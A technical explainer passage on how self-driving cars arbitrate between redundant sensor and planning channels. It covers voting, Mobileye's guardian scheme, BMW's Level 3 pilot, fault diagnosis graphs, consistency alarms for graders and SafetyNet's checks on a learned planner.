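The saving depends on c being small, which the paper argues is likely because of the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can misread irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the paper predicts that it will make the camera miss objects and the lidar report ghosts, as its pulses reflect off droplets. Because the analysis counts misses and false alarms separately, a miss by one sensor and a ghost from another don't combine into a wrong majority. The paper also argues that fog's effect on the lidar will make the car drive slowly, so even an unnecessary emergency stop would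 do little harm.

This argument is plausible for typical errors, but the target concerns very rare ones. A subsystem that just meets its own goal makes about one miss in 100,000 hours, so a test of that length will almost certainly contain no joint misses and cannot be used to distinguish c = 1 from c = 100. If 1% of misses were shared, each subsystem would need a miss rate of 1 in 10 million hours for the joint misses alone to meet the target. The saving would fall from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. The stationary objects in the BMW paper show that two different technologies can err in the same direction.

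Days after the Tempe crash, Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* described detecting and classifying objects as the most basic building block of a self-driving car, but still challenging. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each builds a complete model of its surroundings, whereas many other designs merge the sensor data into a single model. Mobileye claims that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel built this way, while a merged system would need hundreds of millions.

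In a separate account of its safety methods, Mobileye says the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' chances of missing it. That holds only if the misses are independent. The car benefits only if it reacts whenever either subsystem reports the object, which means it also reacts to false alarms from both.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

Voting requires a small number of possible answers. If there are two, at least two of three channels must agree. If there are three, all the channels could disagree, with one outputting "steer left", another "steer right" and the third "go straight". A lane shape is a curve, and three channels will almost never produce exactly the same curve.

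An arbiter could count two trajectories as agreeing if they are close enough, but then someone has to choose how close, and sometimes no two trajectories will be that close. Averaging can be worse, because if one trajectory passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average goes through the obstacle.

*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, the slides of a 2024 lecture by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, describes a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback that replaces the vote. The primary produces a lane shape or trajectory, and the fallback computes its own. The guardian only judges whether the primary's output is valid, which is a yes-or-no decision even when that output is a curve. The car uses the primary's output if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's if not.

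For a yes-or-no question, the scheme gives the same result as a vote, as Mobileye explains in its summary of the lecture. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows their shared result. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, whose result must match one of theirs.

The slides state that if all three components fail independently with a small probability ε, the combined error is of the order of ε². This is easy to check. Let p, g and f be the error rates of the primary, guardian and fallback. The car ends up with a wrong output in three cases:

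- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability pg
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong, with probability p(1 − g)f
- the primary is right, the guardian rejects it anyway and the fallback is wrong, with probability (1 − p)gf

If the three rates are equal, the sum is 3p² − 2p³ again. The guardian can be wrong much more often than the others and still be useful. If the primary and fallback are each wrong once in 1,000 times and the guardian once in 100, the combined error rate is about 2 in 100,000, nearly 50 times lower than the primary's alone.

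Suppose roadworks have moved a motorway lane to the right, but the old markings are still visible. The camera-based primary follows the old markings and predicts that the lane runs straight on. The guardian accepts this prediction because it matches a stored map made before the roadworks. The lidar-based fallback correctly locates the lane by tracing the temporary barriers, but the arbiter never uses its result. If the new lane shifts one metre sideways for every 20 metres of road, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is one metre out of place after one second.

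The same guardian can also reject a correct output. If the primary reads the temporary markings correctly, its output doesn't match the guardian's old map. The lidar-based fallback then takes over and keeps the car in its lane, so the mistake at most makes the ride less comfortable. But if the fallback relied on the same old map, the arbiter would discard the only correct output it had. The formula above omits this common-cause failure between guardian and fallback because it multiplies g and f as if they were independent.

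A stricter checker accepts fewer bad outputs but also rejects more good ones, so developers have to measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats this kind of checker as a binary classifier that either allows a proposal or intervenes, so that engineers can score its decisions against logged driving.

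How much a rejection disrupts the drive depends on what the fallback can do. In simulated tests in *The Safety Shell* (2023), one design switched to a fallback planner whenever a safety channel predicted a collision. The car could not continue its journey after the switch, and the ride became much less comfortable. Another design restricted the main planner's movements but had no second planner, so it could not find a way around a pedestrian walking in the car's lane. Mobileye avoids these problems by making the fallback a full driving system, but this is expensive, and the fallback can then fail in complex ways of its own.

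The opposite choice is a simple fallback that is less likely to share the primary's weaknesses. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses both a vote and a fallback. Several learned perception models feed the main path, and when a monitor finds an inconsistency, a voter excludes the inconsistent models before the car combines the remaining outputs. The fallback path detects objects from geometry, without machine learning. If all the learned models have the same gap in their training, their outputs can agree and still be wrong, but the geometric path may still be right because it doesn't depend on training.

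### The BMW Personal Pilot L3

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. "L3" means Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, at which the driver can look away from the road but has to take over when alerted. While the driver is looking away, the system cannot rely on them to notice an obstacle it has missed.

Werling and colleagues describe its arbiter briefly. A comfort channel combines data from all the sensors and does the normal driving, taking safety limits into account. The system also calculates safety constraints from each sensor channel separately. If the car's current state violates constraints from two or more channels, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

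The vote is well defined because each channel only has to check, on its own evidence, whether the car is breaking a safety limit. The channels don't have to agree on a lane shape or a trajectory. Two such checks together do the guardian's job, and the paper notes that this closely resembles Mobileye's scheme.

Most of the paper works through a simplified version with radar, camera and lidar channels. Each channel tracks the objects around the car, reads the car's speed, and checks mathematically whether every object in the lane is far enough away for that speed. If not, it requests emergency braking. When two of the three channels request it, the arbiter allows emergency braking unless the comfort channel has already responded sufficiently. The comfort channel can be as complicated as smooth driving requires, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Sha's advice to keep the critical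 part simple applies here too, though each voting channel still contains a neural network.

In the paper's main example, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane, and the vehicle in front steers around it. The paper assumes that this happens once in every 50 hours of operation and calculates that, with the vote, the system may fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters. Showing that directly would take about 2 million successful trials, more than a test track or ordinary driving can supply.

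With voting, the engineers can test each channel separately. In the example, they stage the scene 1,000 times, and the three channels miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. To avoid giving the first channel a miss rate of zero, they estimate each rate as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If misses are independent, the vote fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. A test of the whole system would need about 100,000 flawless stops to support the same estimate.

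Those results are still about 20 times too high for the target of 1 in 2 million. By the same formulas, each channel would need about 2,450 trials without a miss to reach it. But if 1% of misses had a shared cause, the joint misses would be about eight times over the limit even then. (BMW's authors chose their figures for clarity, and they say nothing about how the real car performs.)

### How BMW handles shared causes

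Werling and colleagues take shared causes of failure more seriously than the 2017 Mobileye paper does, and much of their method deals with them. BMW trains the channels on separate data sets and checks its training tools for errors that could affect all of them. Engineers then look for conditions that change how well each channel works, such as the angle of the stopped vehicle, how far it sticks out, the car's own speed, or rain. They stage the scene on a test track under different combinations of these conditions and estimate how each condition changes the distance at which a channel detects the vehicle. They include a condition in the model even if its effect on one channel is weak, as long as it affects several.

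Finally, they simulate a large number of encounters, applying the same conditions to all three channels in each one. If the stopped vehicle is at an awkward angle for radar, it is at that same angle for the camera and lidar. The simulation therefore includes joint weaknesses like the one in the spray example, which multiplying three average miss rates would leave out. It can also account for how a condition affects the rest of the system. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and lengthens the distance it needs to stop, so treating the two distances as unrelated would understate the risk.

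This works best for gradual effects. Sudden complete misses are harder because there are so few of them. The paper mentions the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of failures affects every channel together, like the 1% in the earlier calculation, but says that share is difficult to estimate from such rare events. The simulation can only include shared causes that somebody has thought of and tested.

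The three channels in the simplified design also depend on some shared parts. For example, they all get the lane's position from a single component, which estimates it using a camera, a map and satellite positioning. The example treats this component's errors as negligible. But if it placed the lane a metre too far to the left, all three channels could detect the stopped vehicle perfectly and still report that it was not in the way.

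A developer can also reduce shared causes by not letting the system drive in the conditions that produce them. The paper's example, a traffic-jam system, hands control back to the driver in rain, before roadworks and when the jam clears. Voting channels have to handle fewer conditions at 60 km/h on a dry motorway than in a robotaxi that has to operate in most weather.

### The dispute over camera-only sensing

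Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, rejects the premise that more kinds of sensor make a car safer. In April 2021 he argued on Twitter that a car should rely on vision when it disagrees with radar because vision is much more precise, and that it is therefore better to improve vision than to combine the two. Tesla began delivering cars without radar in North America the following month. In August 2025 he went further and wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", in which they disagree with the cameras and the uncertainty about which to rely on adds risk. He said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

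The arithmetic supports him in the case of two sensors and a bad arbiter. Suppose the camera is wrong once in 10,000 times and the radar once in 1,000, independently, and the arbiter picks one at random whenever they disagree. The combined error rate is the average of the two, about 5.5 in 10,000, which is more than five times the camera's rate. If the arbiter always sides with the camera, the radar adds cost without changing the error rate.

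The Tempe car also gives his argument some support, because Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid a possible conflict with Uber's own system. A car with one type of sensor has less trouble with calibration faults, which can make two healthy sensors disagree about where an object is.

But his question has answers that don't require the arbiter to know in advance which sensor is right. A third channel can break the tie, or a guardian can check the camera's output. A car with only two channels can treat false alarms and missed objects differently, and slow down a little when only one channel reports an object. Removing the radar ends the disagreement, but the camera still misses any pedestrian it would have missed before, and the car loses the only sign that the camera might be wrong.

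Cameras can also give conflicting results. Mobileye says its camera subsystem detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras. These methods can disagree, so even a camera-only car needs a way to settle conflicts. If it feeds all its images into one neural network, the network settles conflicts internally, and an outside arbiter can't check how.

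Mobileye's 2024 lecture is the fullest reply from a company that uses several sensor types, although it answers Tesla's general approach and came before Musk's second post. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz accept that adding sensors can fail to help, and they blame how developers combine them. Their artificial problem has three equally reliable inputs, two easy to learn from and one hard. A single network trained on all three quickly learns to use the easy inputs, but then for a very long time does no better than one input alone. Three networks trained separately, followed by a vote, reach an error on the order of ε². This is a theorem about a toy problem, and real driving networks may behave differently, but it would explain how a company could add a radar to a large network and see little benefit.

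In its summary of the lecture, Mobileye concedes that cameras are cheaper and that lidar's cost makes it hard to sell widely, but argues that a camera-only car will struggle to go long enough between failures. It cites a public tracker of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which it says shows only gradual progress. Mobileye is a competitor with its own sensors to sell, and the tracker's data can't separate the effect of using only cameras from the effect of Tesla's training method. Musk gave no figures in his posts. In his 2025 post, he also blamed sensor conflict for Waymo's absence from motorways, but Waymo, whose cars use cameras, radar and lidar, opened motorway trips to the public that November.

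The official evidence comes from an investigation into Full Self-Driving that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. Glare is the standard argument for a second sensor type because, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out, a radar can still measure distance when sunlight blinds a camera. But opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and four crashes don't give a failure rate or show whether a Tesla with radar and a competent arbiter would have avoided them.

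## Finding the faulty subsystem from failed cross-checks

When a radar reports an object and a camera reports a clear road, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Musk would remove the radar, and Mobileye would take a vote. A more general method is to compare many pairs of outputs and use the pattern of passes and failures to work out which subsystem is at fault. Engineers distinguish fault detection, which is noticing that something is wrong, from the harder task of fault identification, which is finding out what.

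Single comparisons are also unreliable. Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian will pass, and timing errors can make two correct detectors fail.

### Camera, lidar and radar

Suppose the camera reports an object in the lane, while lidar and radar both report that the lane is clear. The arbiter tests whether each pair agrees. The camera-lidar and camera-radar tests fail, and the lidar-radar test passes. Assume that a test always passes if both subsystems are right and always fails if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, the test may pass or fail, because they may have made the same error.

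| Faulty subsystems | Could they produce these results? |
|---|---|
| Camera | Yes |
| Lidar | No, the camera-radar test would pass |
| Radar | No, the camera-lidar test would pass |
| Camera and lidar | No, the lidar-radar test would fail |
| Camera and radar | No, the lidar-radar test would fail |
| Lidar and radar | Yes, if they share an error |
| All three | Yes, if lidar and radar share an error and the camera makes a different one |

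If at most one subsystem is faulty, it must be the camera, and a two-out-of-three vote would also overrule the camera. If two may be faulty, lidar and radar could have missed the same object, like the stopped car in the BMW paper. In that case, an arbiter that treated the camera as faulty would discard the only correct report.

Failure rates can make one explanation more likely than the other. Suppose the camera reports a nonexistent object in 1 scene in 1,000, and lidar and radar both miss a real object in 1 scene in 10,000. When the camera reports an object that lidar and radar don't, the camera is wrong about ten times out of eleven. The car should probably still slow down, because there is a 9% chance that a real object is in the lane.

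### The diagnosability condition

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien studied this problem for computers built from several processors. The processors test one another, and an outside observer sees only the complete set of passes and failures, called the syndrome. A system is t-diagnosable if the syndrome always reveals exactly which processors are faulty when at most t of them are.

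Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, set out the model's assumptions. All the processors perform the same computation, and each one is either faulty or sound. A sound processor always judges correctly the ones it tests, but a faulty processor's verdicts can be anything. With n processors, t-diagnosability then requires that

- n ≥ 2t + 1, so that the sound processors are in the majority
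- at least t other processors test each processor

Fault-free processors must be in the majority, or the test results may not show which processors are faulty. With four processors, two of which may be faulty, each pair could pass its own members and fail the other two. The results would then be the same whichever pair was faulty. Each processor also needs at least t testers, where t is the maximum number of faulty processors. With fewer, a processor and all its testers could be faulty without exceeding that limit.

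A ring of five processors, each testing only the next, illustrates both requirements. Suppose processor 1 fails processor 5's test and every other test passes. If at most one processor is faulty, it must be processor 1. If up to two are faulty, processor 2 might be faulty as well, because a faulty processor 1 could wrongly pass it. Five processors are enough to locate two faults, but each would need at least two testers, and here each has only one.

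These two requirements are necessary but don't guarantee diagnosability. Hakimi and Amin gave the full condition in 1974, which also requires every sufficiently large group of processors to test enough processors outside the group. Antonante and colleagues drew the tests for a system of 11 subsystems that works out a car's position from GPS, a map, lidar, cameras and motion sensors. The system is guaranteed to locate only one fault, even though at least two others test each subsystem. This is because one group of eight tests only one subsystem outside itself, and the condition for t = 2 requires at least two.

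By the same arithmetic, cross-checks among three sensor channels can locate at most one fault, and locating two requires at least five subsystems. Comparing outputs over time can also help. In the 2020 paper, tests within each of three snapshots, taken a hundredth of a second apart, can locate one fault, and adding tests between the snapshots raises the total to three. But this total counts a subsystem separately in each snapshot, so one sensor that stays broken throughout counts as all three faults.

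### Diagnostic graphs

Perception systems do not meet some of the 1967 assumptions. A camera detector and a lidar detector perform different computations, and a comparison of their outputs has no sound tester whose result the observer can trust. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) therefore represents the system as a diagnostic graph. Some nodes represent possible faults, such as "the camera output misses an object" or "the lidar detector has received data unlike its training data". Others represent tests, and a line joins each test to every fault that could make it fail. Further nodes record known relations, such as the rule that a subsystem with a faulty output is itself faulty.

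Their simplest algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failures. Each failed test must be linked to at least one fault in the set, and the set must fit the known relations. In the example above, both failed tests involve the camera, so a single camera fault explains them. Finding the smallest set can take a very long time in principle, but standard software does it quickly for the tens or hundreds of faults in a perception system.

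This version ignores passed tests, since two subsystems may pass only because they share an error. This is cautious but discards evidence, and it still favours a camera fault over an error shared by lidar and radar, because the first explanation involves one faulty subsystem and the second involves two.

A second algorithm estimates which set of faults is most probable. Each test has a probability d of detecting a given fault and a probability a of failing when that fault is absent. The probability that a test passes is the product of (1 − d) for each fault that is present and (1 − a) for each that is absent. With d = 0.9 and a = 0.02, a camera-lidar test passes about 96% of the time if both outputs are sound, 10% if one is faulty and 1% if both are.

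The last figure is unrealistic when camera and lidar miss the same object. Their outputs then match, so the test should nearly always pass, but the formula makes a pass less likely than with a single fault. In the experiments, each subsystem also had a separate prior probability of failing, with no term for two sensors failing together. The algorithm can learn from labelled examples that a test is less reliable than it looks, but this formula describes common-cause failure poorly.

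The paper also trains graph neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to predict the faults directly from the graph and the test results.

### The simulated driving tests

Antonante and colleagues tried all these methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. The simulated car had lidar, camera and radar detectors, and a fourth subsystem that combined their outputs. Each output could have three kinds of fault: a missed or ghost object, an object more than 2.5 metres out of position, or a wrong label. Each of the six pairs of outputs had one test for each kind of fault, making 18 tests in total.

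The test for missed and ghost objects only compared how many objects each subsystem reported in the area both could see. A camera that missed a pedestrian but reported a ghost elsewhere would pass this test, although the position test might catch the error.

They built ten scenes and varied the time of day and the weather. The scenes included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck, and two turkeys walking into the road. The simulator provided the true position of every object, so the researchers could label each fault. They measured the results below on 165 of the 1,650 snapshots.

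| Method | Correct on which faults are present | Correct on whether any fault is present | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame everything a failed test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Blame the lower-ranked subsystem | 92.4% | 89.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% | 3.25 ms |
| Most probable set of faults | 93.3% | 76.7% | 0.79 ms |
| Best neural network | 92.8% | 76.7% | 0.59 ms |

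Run time is not an obstacle. The gain in accuracy is less impressive, because a fixed ranking (radar first, then the combined output, lidar and camera) came within a percentage point of the best method. With only 165 snapshots, probably from the same ten scenes as the training data, a gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference. However, with two consecutive snapshots combined, the ranking fell to 90.2%, while the most probable set reached 93.6%. A fixed ranking also treats the camera as faulty every time it disagrees with another sensor, which is dangerous when the camera is right.

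The method that was best at identifying which fault had occurred was among the worst at detecting that one had, because it can attribute a failed test to an error in the test itself. An arbiter could sensibly use both approaches, treating any failed test as a reason for caution and using the probabilities as a guide to the cause. The 93.3% also counts every absent fault that the method correctly did not report. On single snapshots, about 85% of the faults it reported were real, but it found only about 67% of the real ones.

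How many faults the graph is guaranteed to locate depends heavily on what the designer assumes about the tests. The maximum is five if a test always fails when any of its faults is present, three if it may pass only when all of them are present, and zero if it may pass whenever any of them is present. The experiments with the smallest-set algorithm used the last assumption.

The researchers also tested a scene that none of the methods had trained on, in which a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 metres per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave 7.5 seconds of warning on average.

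For a few metres of the drive, however, the alarm stopped. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it, so no test failed. This is the shared error from the table, and it occurred in the paper's own demonstration. A tracker that retained the radar's earlier detection could have helped. The monitor also had no control over the car, and the paper leaves the choice of response to later work. The warning times show that braking could have prevented the collision, but the paper did not demonstrate a complete system that did so.

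### When a subsystem fault matters

A fault in one subsystem often does no harm. Perception may misjudge the position of a car on the far side of a divided motorway, or stop detecting a pedestrian for a tenth of a second and detect her again before the planner reacts. The planned path may also leave enough room that the error doesn't matter. An arbiter that stopped the self-driving car for every fault it identified would stop it very often.

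A follow-up from MIT, *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), judges a perception fault by its effect on the plan. When a monitor detects a fault, the method constructs a plausible alternative scene, such as one that contains the missing object, and compares the risk of the car's trajectory in the two versions. The risk rating therefore depends on how the error affects the trajectory's safety, not on the error's size. In tests on the nuPlan driving data, the method doubled the best earlier method's F1-score, which combines the share of triggered manoeuvres that were necessary with the share of necessary manoeuvres that were triggered. The method resembles Gilpin's untested idea of simulating alternative premises and has the same weakness, since the alternative scene has to include the real danger.

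Another approach is to give each subsystem its own condition and see which one fails. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a tool that checks conditions written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. Besides a pass or failure, the tool calculates a margin, for instance that the robot stayed 5 centimetres outside its limit. They applied it to a simulated Toyota household robot with these conditions:

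| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Whole robot | Its true distance from every obstacle stays above 0.3 m |
| Perception | No reported position is wrong by 0.1 m or more for a full five seconds |
| Planner | The path stays more than 0.2 m from every obstacle that perception reports |
| Controller | The robot does not stray too far from the path for a full five seconds |

The planner's condition uses the obstacles that perception reports, even if those reports are wrong. If perception misses a desk and the planner sends the robot into it, the planner has still met its condition, and the perception condition should fail. The whole-robot condition uses true positions, because the robot can hit a desk that perception missed.

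The researchers then deliberately broke the planner so that it gave the robot wrong points to drive to, and the robot hit a desk. The planner's condition failed first, then the whole-robot condition, while perception and control stayed within their limits. These results correctly identified the planner as the faulty subsystem, though the test covered only one planted fault in one simulated robot. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a subsystem can fail its condition without the robot failing, so they use the conditions mainly to find a suspect once the whole robot has failed.

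The five-second allowance prevents the tool from flagging brief, harmless errors, but it also means perception could be wrong for long enough to cause a collision without breaking its condition. The robot can travel 1.1 metres in five seconds at its top speed, and a car at 20 metres per second would travel 100 metres. After such a crash, all three subsystems would appear sound.

The bigger obstacle outside a simulator is that the perception condition compares each reported position with the true one, which isn't available to a real robot. The robot would have to compare the reported position with another sensor's reading, and a failed check would again not show which of the two was wrong.

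### What disagreement reveals without an answer key

All these methods identify a faulty subsystem by making assumptions about the faults, such as how many there are or how likely each one is. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines what disagreement proves without such assumptions. It focuses mainly on language models that grade other language models' work, but the logic applies to any subsystems that choose from a fixed set of answers.

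Suppose two experts answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. Exactly one of them is right on each of those four, and they are either both right or both wrong on each of the other six. Their scores therefore add up to at most 4 + 12 = 16. They could score 8 and 8, or 10 and 6, but they can't both score 9. So if we require both experts to be at least 90% accurate, we know without an answer key that at least one of them falls short.

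Corrada-Emmanuel's method can work with even less information, just the number of times each expert gave each answer. Suppose an expert labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b". Without those counts, there are 286 possible combinations of the answer key's totals and the number of correct answers for each label. The counts reduce these to 35, because zero to four of the "a" answers and zero to six of the "b" answers can be right. For example, if three "a" answers and one "b" answer are correct, the key can't contain seven "a" items, because the three correct "a" answers and the five wrong "b" answers make eight.

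Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into an alarm that sounds when no possible answer key lets every expert meet a required accuracy on every label. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), he describes the alarm as free of false positives, which is logically correct as long as the calculation is right and an answer key exists.

His worked case has two graders who each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the first, the second or a tie. A panel of human researchers picked the first 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports that the alarm sounds for any required accuracy above 46%. But these totals allow both graders to be at least two-thirds correct on every label. If the true answers were 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, GPT-4 could have got 4, 15 and 3 of them right, and the panel 5, 10 and 4. For both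 graders to exceed two-thirds on every label, the true answers could include at most 5 firsts, 14 seconds and 4 ties, which accounts for only 23 of the 25 pairs. The alarm should therefore start at about 67%. With the published threshold, it would sound even when both graders might be accurate enough.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the bad grader. In the ten-question example, scores of 10 and 6 fit the answers as well as 6 and 10. The alarm also can't detect experts who agree but are wrong, because complete agreement is compatible with any score from 0 to 10. In an earlier version of the method, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), the user has to choose the size of the test and how much disagreement should trigger an alarm.

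The logic also assumes that the questions have right answers. The human experts in the chatbot comparisons agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, and some of their disagreements may have had no right answer. Similarly, when a plastic bag blows across a car's lane, the lidar may report an object while the camera reports a clear lane. Both may be working as designed, and the fault is then in a specification that doesn't define whether a bag counts as an obstacle.

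## Checking a learned planner's route: SafetyNet and arbitration graphs

Even when all the detectors agree about what is on the road, the planner can still propose a trajectory that hits something. This conflict is easier to settle than one between two detectors, because the arbiter has a definite picture of the road to test the trajectory against. It can calculate whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path stays on the road, and whether it hits another vehicle. Deciding what the car should do when the trajectory fails is harder.

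The problem became more pressing when developers began to train planners instead of writing them. A conventional planner scores possible trajectories with a formula that engineers have to retune for new kinds of situations. A learned planner copies human drivers and improves with more recordings, but nobody can guarantee what it will do. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that uses a learned planner and runs a small set of hand-written checks on its output. The team, from Toyota's self-driving division, tested the system on public roads in San Francisco.

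### One trajectory through SafetyNet

The learned planner receives the perception system's list of the position, size and type of each road user, rather than camera images. It also receives a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the route. A neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving turns these inputs into a trajectory, a series of closely spaced points. Each point has a position, heading, speed, acceleration, curvature and jerk.

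The planner tended to treat all vehicles as about the same size. It might, for example, plan a smooth path past a bus that leaves enough room for a car but not for the back half of the bus.

In the first, physical test, the checking layer compares the jerk, acceleration, curvature and sideways acceleration at every point of the trajectory with limits that engineers found by testing the real vehicle and usually tightened for comfort. The path past the bus is gentle, so it passes.

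A trajectory fails the next checks if it leaves the drivable surface, runs a red light or a stop sign, or takes another road user's right of way. This trajectory passes them all.

The third test checks for collisions. A separate subsystem predicts where each road user will be, and the layer checks whether the car's outline overlaps any of theirs at any point along the trajectory. It also rejects trajectories that leave too short a gap or too little time to react. The layer uses the full length of the bus, finds an overlap, and rejects the trajectory, because a trajectory must pass every test.

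The layer then generates replacements that follow the lane. Some hold the car's speed, some keep a set distance behind the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer runs the same tests on each replacement, and the car follows the one that passes and is closest to the learned planner's trajectory, measured point by point. In the bus example, holding speed would probably fail, while dropping back and stopping would both pass. The car would drop back, because that is closer to the planner's trajectory than stopping.

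This choice avoids an emergency stop when a milder correction is enough. But the passing trajectory closest to the rejected one may be only just within the limits. An arbiter that ranked the replacements by safety margin would often choose differently. Vitelli and colleagues don't specify what the car does if every replacement, including the emergency stops, fails the checks.

### What the simulations measured

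The main test used 80 hours of recorded city driving that the planner had not trained on, cut into 25-second scenes. In each scene, the simulated car followed its own decisions and could drift away from what the human driver had done. The other road users kept to their recorded paths but could brake to avoid a collision. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With the checking layer | Change |
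|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (within 5 cm of a road user, obstacle or road edge) | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Discomfort braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A close call means coming within 25 centimetres of another road user, being less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, or following less than one second behind. Discomfort braking is braking that builds up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The car counts as passive when it is behind the recorded car's position and more than 5 metres per second slower. Vitelli and colleagues regard the extra passivity as a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions.

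The drop in collisions is too large to be chance, but the remaining rate is uncertain. At an average of 15 miles per hour, 80 hours of city driving is about 1,200 miles, so a rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles would mean only five or six collisions. Part of the improvement is also expected, because the layer tests jerk, gaps and time to collision, and the scoring uses the same quantities. The simulator treats the recorded perception output as the truth, so the results do not cover obstacles missing from the planner's input.

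The researchers sorted through the rejected trajectories by hand and found several faults in the planner. It cut corners so closely that it left the drivable surface, and it misjudged large vehicles. It also sometimes failed to give way to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. The researchers traced this failure to the artificial disturbances they had added to the training data. An arbiter that records why it rejected each output gives developers a list of things to fix.

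Collisions stayed close to zero with the layer switched on, even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that developers could safely deploy immature planners this way. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a worse planner will more often take the car into situations that the layer handles badly. In one such situation they describe, the learned planner had brought the car close to the centre line through a series of trajectories that each passed the layer's tests. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the car no longer had enough room to escape, and the layer could not find a replacement trajectory that left a comfortable distance.

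The car drove more than 150 miles on San Francisco roads with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That shows how often the layer disagreed with the planner in real traffic, but the drive was too short to confirm the collision rate. Even at the simulated rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles, 150 miles would contain fewer than one collision on average.

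Many newer planners are end-to-end systems, in which a large trained network turns sensor data into a trajectory. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public evidence for their safety still consists of benchmark scores, and practical systems will probably need a runtime layer that limits or monitors the learned planner. Some of these networks also write out their reasoning before they act, which allows a new consistency check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that compares the trajectory with the network's own description of the manoeuvre. It could catch a network that describes slowing for a cyclist and then plans to speed up. But a trajectory can match its description and still be dangerous, so this check can only supplement collision tests.

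### A safe following distance

SafetyNet's collision test depends on predicting what other road users will do, and in the centre-line case the prediction was wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye take a different approach. They calculate how much room a car needs if the vehicle ahead does the worst thing that one could reasonably expect, which is to brake hard without warning. The minimum safe distance is

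d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

where

- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, the one doing the calculation
- v_f is the speed of the front car
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that response time
- b_min is the braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car

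The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming it accelerates until then. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets d to zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop, so d is 40.4 metres. A one-second gap at this speed is only 20 metres, just enough to avoid counting as a close call in SafetyNet's scoring.

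Under the rule that accompanies the formula, the rear car has the response time ρ to react once the gap becomes unsafe, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Because d allows for the worst case, the rear car can't hit the front car during this response. The same argument applies to each later dangerous period, and this proof by induction makes the distance test a formal check. A car that obeys the rule will never run into the back of the one ahead, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max and the rear car can brake at b_min.

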